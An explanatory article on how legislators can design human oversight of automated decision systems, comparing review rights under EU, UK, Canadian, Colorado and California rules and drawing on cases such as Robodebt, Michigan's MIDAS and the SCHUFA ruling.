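# Human oversight of AI systems and how legislators can design it

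## What human oversight of an AI system means

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of monitoring the system and intervening in it to reduce the risk of harm from its use. The person assigned this work is the overseer. Governments and companies use AI systems to score job applicants, read medical scans, sort benefit claims and steer vehicles. All of these systems sometimes make mistakes, which can leave someone without a job, a correct diagnosis or the money for a month's rent. Legislators often respond by requiring human oversight. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for instance, requires it for every high-risk system, meaning one that the Act regulates more strictly because of what people use it for. What overseers do varies a great deal.

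### One benefit claim

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system that reads each new claim and recommends paying or refusing it. The system recommends refusing the claim of a woman whose payslips do not match the income she declared. The organisation that developed the system, or put it on the market under its own name, is the provider. The agency, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer.

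Before an AI system handles any claims, an official can test it and approve or block its use. Once it is running, a caseworker can decide each claim and treat the system's recommendation as advice. Alternatively, the agency can let the system issue refusals automatically while a supervisor monitors the cases and pulls out any that look wrong. After a refusal, an appeals officer can hear the claimant's objection and reverse the decision. Months later, an auditor can sample the logs and find that refusals are concentrated among people with irregular working hours. At any time, someone with the authority can order the whole system shut down.

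All of these people might be called "human oversight", but they can do very different things for this claimant. The caseworker can prevent the refusal. The appeals officer can help only if she appeals, which takes time and nerve. The auditor will probably never open her file, though the audit may protect later claimants like her.

In a narrower use of AI, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. The department says that staff will make all decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). A month earlier, it told a member of Parliament that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both assurances concern what happens after selection. A caseworker who decides each selected claim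 fairly may still not see who gets selected and who does not.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most writers distinguish between arrangements with a human in the loop and those with a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Some writers add a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weakness of each. Case-by-case approval is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping as the caseload grows. Monitoring is faster but depends on vigilance, which fades. Bulk review can handle a large volume of decisions, but reviewers notice harm to individuals late.

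The phrase "human in the loop" has no stable meaning. In the *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024), it means human intervention at every stage of a system's life, which involves much more than approving decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the confusion to three fields that each used the phrase differently. In aviation, the human in the loop is a user who must prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, a person who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, someone whose responses help train the model. Organisations can also have a motive to be vague, because, as *Humanwashing* (2026) points out, a rule that exempts systems in which a human plays a part gives them a reason to claim human involvement without saying more.

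Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the spatial picture with a distinction based on cause and effect: what happens if the person does nothing. If the refusal letter waits in a queue until a caseworker clicks "approve", no decision is made without her. Her role is constitutive because the process needs her act to continue. If the letter instead goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it, the claimant loses her money when the caseworker does nothing. The caseworker's role is then corrective, since she can only intervene in a process that runs without her. The caseworker, the screen and the information can be identical in the two cases. A widely used scale of automation puts them at adjacent levels, five and six, as though a veto window were just slightly more automation than an approval.

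A person can have a corrective role without reviewing decisions live, meaning before they take effect. A supervisor who reads the logs every week and has the model retrained corrects future decisions. So does an official who sets limits in advance, such as a rule that the system may never refuse a claim when the documents conflict. Baum and Laux count setting limits as a human-on-the-loop role as long as someone can revise them after seeing how the system behaves; a choice that nobody can revisit is part of the system's design. Only live review can stop a wrong decision before it affects a particular claimant. Review counts as live even if it is slow, as when someone checks a batch of refusals on Friday and posts them on Monday.

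### Why an approver may not be an overseer

Baum and Laux conclude from this distinction that a person can be a required step in a decision without overseeing it. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. A caseworker who clicks through hundreds of refusals a day, for example, is a required step in each one but may not be checking any of them.

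The EU's data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, this could exempt a decision that a person approves with little scrutiny. The AI Act calls for effective oversight, which such approval does not provide. A well-prepared person who monitors the system and can intervene ("on the loop") may therefore protect a claimant better than someone who approves each decision as a formality ("in the loop").

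Baum and Laux accept that a caseworker who reads the file, disagrees with the machine and declines to sign is overseeing it, but they describe her as holding two roles that interfere with each other. Her role as approver makes her part of the process, but she needs some distance from it to be its overseer. They expect conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Where no one else can plausibly do the job, they suggest placing an independent overseer at another level of the organisation and designing the system to show the caseworker when her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

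This is partly a matter of definition. If oversight must be corrective, a person whose role is only to approve is not an overseer. Baum and Laux are open about proposing a vocabulary rather than interpreting the Act's own terms, and a court need not adopt it. But whatever the definition, a legislature that requires a signature has only made the process pause. It still has to provide for the preparation, time and authority the signatory needs to use that pause well.

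### The task layer and the oversight layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity. Being near a system doesn't count as overseeing it, and an organisation has to assign people to the work and train them. The paper separates the task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work. It was written by a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, including Baum and Laux, who met at a seminar in Germany in 2025.

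The main example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding in head CT scans. The tool marks suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency clinicians look at the marks, interpret the images and decide on treatment. The risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and an unnecessary intervention. All of this, together with the hospital's protocols and IT, belongs to the task layer. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits decisions, clinical safety officers who watch for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy), software that records diagnoses or flags possible mistakes, and the working time the hospital sets aside for checking.

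Monitoring and intervention connect the layers. Overseers monitor by comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as an error threshold or a professional norm. They then assess the risk and decide whether to act. They can intervene by correcting an output, halting the process, escalating a case or having the system retrained, and then resume monitoring. One person can work in both layers. For example, a radiologist who uses an AI tool, spots a false alarm and changes the report is both user and overseer. The roles can also be separate. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the person operating an AI system may be only its user while somebody else oversees it.

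Gaube and colleagues split the oversight layer into at least three layers, because people who see only one case at a time cannot detect some problems. The benefits agency would need the same division.

| Layer | In the hospital | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient | A supervisor stops one refusal before it goes out |
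| Systemic | A system designer notices drift across many scans and retrains the model | An analyst sees refusals rising among people with irregular hours and has the model changed |
| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | A compliance officer finds that the agency is breaking its legal duties and has the system suspended |

They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The first is handover, in which the tool fails or meets a scan beyond its competence and a radiologist takes over. She can do this safely only if she already knows what is going on. The second is error detection, which is harder because the tool gives no sign of trouble. The radiologist has to notice the bleed on a scan that the tool passed as clear, and then decide whether to override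 the tool by rejecting or changing its output. Experiments show that people often miss such errors. The third is synergy, in which she overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone reliably enough that she and the tool together do better than either would separately. A radiologist who overrode everything would never let an AI error through, but the tool would then serve no purpose. A statute that requires only "effective" oversight leaves it unclear which of these the hospital must achieve.

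### What the person is there for

Reducing harm is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price count nine, and they complain that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. This matters because the powers a person needs depend on the reason for involving them.

One reason for human oversight is accuracy. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many never checked. When claimants did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent in cases decided without a human. Where a human reviewer had been involved, 44 per cent of the fraud allegations were still wrong. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, so the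 gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed, but 44 per cent is a very high error rate for a process that includes a person. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

A person may also oversee a system to catch decisions that are right in general but wrong for a particular individual. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. The overseer must know the patient to make this kind of correction.

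Checking fairness between groups requires almost the opposite vantage point. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that scores recorded interviews. It transcribes speech less accurately when the sound is poor, and even less accurately if the applicant's first language is not English, which can lower those applicants' scores. The hiring manager can disregard a score that looks odd, but she meets applicants one at a time. The technician, who never meets applicants but compares scores across groups, is far better placed to see the pattern.

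Dignity is a different reason to keep a human involved. Some people think that letting a machine settle an important matter in someone's life treats that person as a bundle of data, whether or not the machine is right. In the strong version of this argument, the mere presence of a human decision-maker shows respect. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to the claimant's side and being open to persuasion. Under either version, a legislature could sensibly keep a caseworker who is somewhat less accurate than the software, but it should recognize that it is giving up some accuracy for the sake of dignity.

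Legitimacy, the acceptance of a decision as properly made, depends partly on the reasons given for it. Someone whose job is to explain a refusal must understand how the system reached it but, unlike someone whose job is to correct errors, does not need the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, who found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The source of the data had a much larger effect, so adding a person may do little for the legitimacy of a decision based on data gathered for another purpose.

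Other reasons on the list are to provide a backstop in an emergency, slow a process down, protect jobs, help people deal with the software, and simply show that something has been done. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now serve that last purpose.

### Oversight and accountability

Legislators also want someone to hold to account, and they easily mistake this for oversight. Accountability means that a person or organisation must explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. An agency can easily create the appearance of accountability by recording a caseworker's name against every refusal, but if the caseworker had forty seconds per file and no means of changing the outcome, nobody oversaw the decision. Oversight can also exist without accountability. A skilled team may routinely stop bad refusals, while a claimant whose case it missed can find nobody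 obliged to answer her.

Crootof and colleagues link oversight to responsibility through the overseer's power to act. A doctor who receives a software recommendation and has the information, judgement and time to reject it can fairly be held responsible for the diagnosis. They contrast this doctor with a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell complainants "that's all the computer will let me do". Naming more overseers does not settle who is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues listed who did what in the hiring example, they found two designated overseers and a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other.

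In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, rejects the practice of adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Its follow-up, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), calls for a search for root causes after a failure rather than for a scapegoat. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is badly designed, and the organisation should not use it until it has dealt with the risks.

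## Rights to a human decision or a human review

The woman in the benefits example has no say in how the agency staffs its oversight, but depending on where she lives, the law may entitle her to a decision not made by a machine alone, an explanation of the refusal, or a review of her case by a person. Each right has a trigger, the facts that must be present before she can rely on it. Deployers that want to avoid the corresponding duties have an interest in staying just outside the trigger, and often the cheapest way is to add a person who has no effect on the decision.

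### Decisions that a machine takes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article does not apply if any of these elements is missing.

The GDPR right applies only if there is a decision. The regulation does not define the word, but its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Software that only puts a claim in a queue for checking is harder to classify, because nothing has happened to the claimant yet.

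The decision also has to be solely automated. Under their joint guidelines, revised in 2018, the European data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers take the "solely automated" condition to require a human in the loop. On that reading, an agency would fall outside Article 22 if a caseworker approved its refusals without reading them, a result the authorities reject.

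Finally, the effect has to be serious, which rules out something like a film recommendation. Cancelling a contract or denying a statutory benefit changes someone's legal position. Refusing someone a loan or a job interview may not change their legal position, but it can matter just as much.

Even when these conditions are met, an organisation may fully automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. In contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least offer human intervention and let the person give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. Public agencies usually act under such laws, so what a benefits claimant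 can demand depends largely on what her national parliament has enacted.

The right to human intervention therefore exists only where a machine lawfully made the decision alone. If a caseworker took a meaningful part in the refusal, Article 22 does not entitle the claimant to intervention by a second person, however badly the caseworker did the job. The claimant has to use the ordinary appeals process instead.

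The wording of Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would, among other things, recast the article as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing text applies until those negotiations succeed.

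### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a loan applicant, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

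The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan. The judges were concerned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

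The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. This settled an old dispute about whether organisations may take such decisions until somebody objects.

The SCHUFA ruling matters beyond credit. Suppose the benefits agency buys a risk score from a contractor, and its caseworkers refuse nearly everyone who scores badly. The caseworkers formally make the decisions, but under the ruling a court could treat the score itself as the decision and hold the contractor responsible for it. The judgment gives no threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score, and the facts of the case were unusually clear. A deployer can respond by telling its staff to treat the score as one factor among several, but the instruction alone does not show whether they do.

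### Britain's safeguards in place of a bar

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. An organisation may now rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, to make solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. It must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Solely automated decisions that use sensitive data are still prohibited, with some exceptions.

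The Act itself defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers may make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to close loopholes or to declare a very light check sufficient.

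In evidence for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the barrister Louise Hooper told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that campaign groups think the Act weakened the earlier protections. Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, said that people have a right to information about automated decisions but no matching right to know when AI has contributed to a process that includes a human.

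Agencies have an odd incentive to add a caseworker, because they can then avoid the duties to offer human intervention and to tell the claimant about the automated decision. Lefley gave the example of police facial recognition, where officers need not disclose that they used the tool in a particular person's case. Someone who does not know that a system scored or matched them has no reason to challenge the result.

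### Triggers that a signature does not switch off

Other rules apply even if a human takes part in the decision. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019 and has revised several times, covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is used to score the system's likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and how long those effects would last. The score places the system at one of four levels, from minor and easily reversible effects (Level I) to very serious and irreversible ones (Level IV). The system may decide by itself at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Requirements for explanation and expert review also become stricter as the level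 rises.

The directive's weak point is that departments score their own projects. Good answers on risk mitigation can reduce the score by 15 per cent, enough to move a borderline system from Level III to Level II, where no human has to make the decision. But departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can check the answers. The level also applies to the whole system rather than to each case, so a system whose typical effects are moderate may still issue a refusal that causes a claimant to lose her home. Because the directive is government policy and not a statute, the Treasury Board can change it without a vote in Parliament.

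Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never implemented it, and Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits. It applies if an automated system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and can request meaningful human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

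*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules, which start on the same day, cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A covered business must generally offer either an opt-out from the technology or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Because the two states' rules have different triggers, an employer whose recruiter conscientiously checks an AI ranking may owe a rejected applicant a review in Colorado but not in California.

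The EU's AI Act also creates a right that applies even when a human is involved in the decision, but it is only a right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act's original timetable, the right applies from 2 August 2026.

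Article 86 applies only where other EU law provides no such right. For solely automated decisions, the GDPR already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that a company must explain in intelligible terms how it used the person's data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. It may help to show how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must see the material and weigh the interests. These rules do not oblige anyone to reconsider the refusal, but the explanation can show the applicant what to contest.

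### Telling a reviewer from a rubber stamp

The European guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

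The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test in April 2023, in a case that drivers brought against Uber. Uber had deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud flagged by its software, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court was looking for evidence that the employees' review could have changed the decision.

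Colorado's attorney general has tried to address the problem of proof with a presumption. An interim draft of the implementing rules, dated 6 October 2026, presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool.

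He is right about that, and with a good tool it will happen often. But a deployer can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The deployer holds those records and the applicant does not, so it makes sense to put the burden on the deployer. A deployer that fails to rebut the presumption also faces fairly light duties. It must give notices and, on request, look at the decision again. Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers go on avoiding responsibility.

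| Rule | What triggers it | Can a human's involvement switch it off? | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | Yes, if meaningful; a score may still count as the decision | Human intervention and a way to contest, in contract and consent cases |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes, if meaningful | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
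| Canada's directive | A federal system that makes or assists a decision | No | An explanation and recourse; a human final decision at Levels III and IV |
| Colorado | An output that materially influences an adverse decision | No, if the output still influenced the result | Correction, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| California | Technology that substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, if the reviewer meets the three-part test | Generally an opt-out or a human appeal |
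| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | No | An explanation |

### What happens after a refusal

A right to review is of little use unless the person knows about the decision, learns the reasons, and can present new facts to someone who is free to change it. Colorado's rulemaking covers these steps in unusual detail. The statute gives the deployer thirty days after an adverse decision to describe, in plain language, what it decided and what part the system played. Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) issued in August would have required specific reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal standards".

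Under the August draft, the person could explain what they contested and send in evidence. If the deployer had obtained the disputed data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's word would be enough to establish that it was wrong. The deployer would then have to redo the decision with the corrected data. For a full review, the deployer would have to find, where feasible, a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who did. The reviewer could not use an automated decision system to help. The deployer would have 45 days to reply, with reasons that addressed the evidence, and would have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. The October draft replaced this text, and Crenshaw complains that the new section on human review remains more prescriptive than the statute.

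The August draft also addressed the risk that a reviewer would examine the wrong thing. In one of its examples, software predicts that a tenant will not pay rent, and a property company declines to renew the lease. The tenant discovers that the system counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared them of. Checking whether the software worked properly would not reveal the error, because the software never had the result of the investigation, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In another example, the data are correct and the tenant has always paid on time, which suggests that the system malfunctioned, so the reviewer has to examine the system itself.

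In a third, less reassuring example, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card because their credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer confirms that the system applied the threshold correctly but doesn't look at the underlying evidence. This seems inconsistent with the statute, whose definition of meaningful human review includes considering relevant, available primary evidence. It also means that nobody checks whether the threshold is sensible.

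The words "commercially reasonable" may prove to be the largest gap. The test in the August draft would have weighed the harm and its reversibility against the cost of review and the deployer's size. The draft would have presumed review to be reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and required the deployer to prove otherwise. In less serious cases, a company could argue that having a person review a rejected job application costs too much.

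Enforcement is also limited. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, many industries are exempt and individuals cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company sixty days to fix the violation if it can be fixed. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

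### Robodebt

Australia had most of the procedures for individual review when its government ran the Robodebt scheme, yet the scheme lasted more than four years. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's data often showed only what an employer had paid over a year. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her annual earnings of A$13,000 would average A$500 over 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$6,500 while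 on benefits, and the system would calculate a debt from that nonexistent income.

Officials had long known that tax data and declared income often did not match. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was a reason to investigate. A compliance officer looked at the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, used legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer. Officers sometimes used averaging, but not as the routine basis for debts on this scale. Robodebt removed most of this work. It sent people letters asking them to confirm or correct their income online, and if they did not reply or could not produce the details, it applied the average. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

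The saving came from making recipients do the investigation. To disprove a debt, people had to find payslips or bank statements, often several years old and sometimes from employers that had closed. Some never received the letters because they had moved. Early letters did not include the number of the dedicated helpline. The government recovered money by withholding it from benefits and tax refunds, and it passed some debts to private collectors. Many people paid because they assumed the government's figures must be right. The Commission also heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

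People could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and those who did often won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt, and other members reached the same conclusion. The department recalculated the debts of people who won, but it did not accept the point as a general rule and went on averaging everyone else's income. It also did not appeal against the rulings. An appeal would have taken the issue to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions. First-tier decisions were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt could not find them.

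When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero, so the court no longer had a live dispute over averaging to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a declaration in November 2019 that her debt was invalid, after the government conceded the point. By then the government had stopped relying on averaging alone, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. It had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people.

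A right to human intervention would have helped the people affected by Robodebt who used it, and in effect many of them had one. But the flaw was in a rule that applied to everyone, which no caseworker reviewing a single file had the power to change. The system's central step was a division, and it involved no sophisticated AI. Robodebt would have had a good claim to the exemption that Crenshaw asks Colorado to create for tools that apply fixed criteria set by people. Crenshaw argues that such tools exercise no discretion of their own.

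### From one file back to the system

Each successful appeal against a Robodebt notice was also evidence about the other notices. The Royal Commission found that the department had no proper system for identifying tribunal decisions with wider legal significance, and it recommended creating one and publishing such decisions. When Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024, Parliament gave the new body's president the function of telling ministers about systemic problems that its cases reveal. This makes it harder for ministers to claim that they were never warned, although they can still ignore the warning.

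Colorado's rules do less to connect the two levels. Under the August draft, a reviewer who found a malfunction could have the system corrected and the decision about the tenant run again, but the human review rule did not require the company to reopen decisions that the same fault had produced for other tenants. The attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on the time companies received to cure violations, but the statute does not require the report to include how many decisions reviewers overturned or why.

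For appeals to help correct the system, the benefits agency's appeals officer would need to record why she reversed each refusal, and someone with authority over the system would need to read those records. If several claimants with irregular hours won for the same reason, the agency would suspend the rule behind their refusals and look for everyone else it affected, including people who never complained. The agency cannot learn from appeals alone how many such people there are. Those who appeal tend to have more time, confidence or help than those who give up, so a low appeal rate may mean that the decisions are good or that people cannot face contesting them. To find out which, the agency has to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged.

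## What an overseer needs to do the job

A caseworker who checks an AI system's refusals can do it well only if she understands the system, sees the relevant facts, and has the power and time to change the result. The EU's AI Act covers most of this. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint suitable people to do it. Neither sets how much time an overseer should have for each case.

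### The five abilities in Article 14

Oversight under the Act is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. At the benefits agency, the supervisor would need to know, for instance, that the model often misreads the payslips of people with two jobs. She could learn this from a good manual, but she would also need a display that shows when refusals have doubled since Monday.

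Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still give in to it.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "0.8" next to a claim, the caseworker needs to know whether that means 80 per cent of similar claims turned out to be ineligible, or only that this claim looks more suspicious than most.

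Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all, "in any particular situation". Software that lets a caseworker comment on a refusal but not stop it would not meet this requirement.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. What counts as safe depends on the system. A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving, but a benefits system that stops in the middle of the month could leave thousands of people without money, so the agency would need staff who can process claims by hand.

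A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. They need to work separately because an officer who sees that a colleague has confirmed the match may just agree. But the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, and a false match can lead to an arrest, so the exception could remove the second check where people most need it.

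### What the provider builds and what the deployer arranges

A provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the built-in measures should, where appropriate, include limits that the system cannot override. One example would be a cap on the refusals it can issue each day.

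Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must keep the system's logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An agency that kept logs for only six months might have none to show a claimant whose appeal was heard after a year.

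In practice, the provider builds the override button and explains the score, while the agency decides who may press the button and how many files that person must get through in a day. The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures, so a lot depends on how specific the provider's instructions are. If they require a trained caseworker to compare the payslips with the declared income before every refusal, the agency has to provide one. If they only recommend "human review", the agency decides almost everything. Providers have little reason to write demanding instructions, because requiring twenty minutes of staff time per case makes their product look expensive.

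Sometimes the provider does not have the information that overseers need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with staff at a bank, examines a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The model helps to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The provider, which assembles the recruitment system, is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the necessary technical details from the model's developer. It then cannot pass them to the employer, whose recruiter is supposed to understand the system's limits.

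The EU has relaxed a broader duty to train staff. The original Act obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendments, they have only had to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, but only the weaker literacy rule applies to a caseworker who uses an AI tool outside that category.

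Competence and authority are also hard to prove. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams assume an organisation chart is enough proof. A chart identifies the overseer but doesn't show whether she has the training or authority to reject an output.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

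Some systems will have longer to comply. A provider that lawfully put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A benefits agency that installs an existing product in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply.

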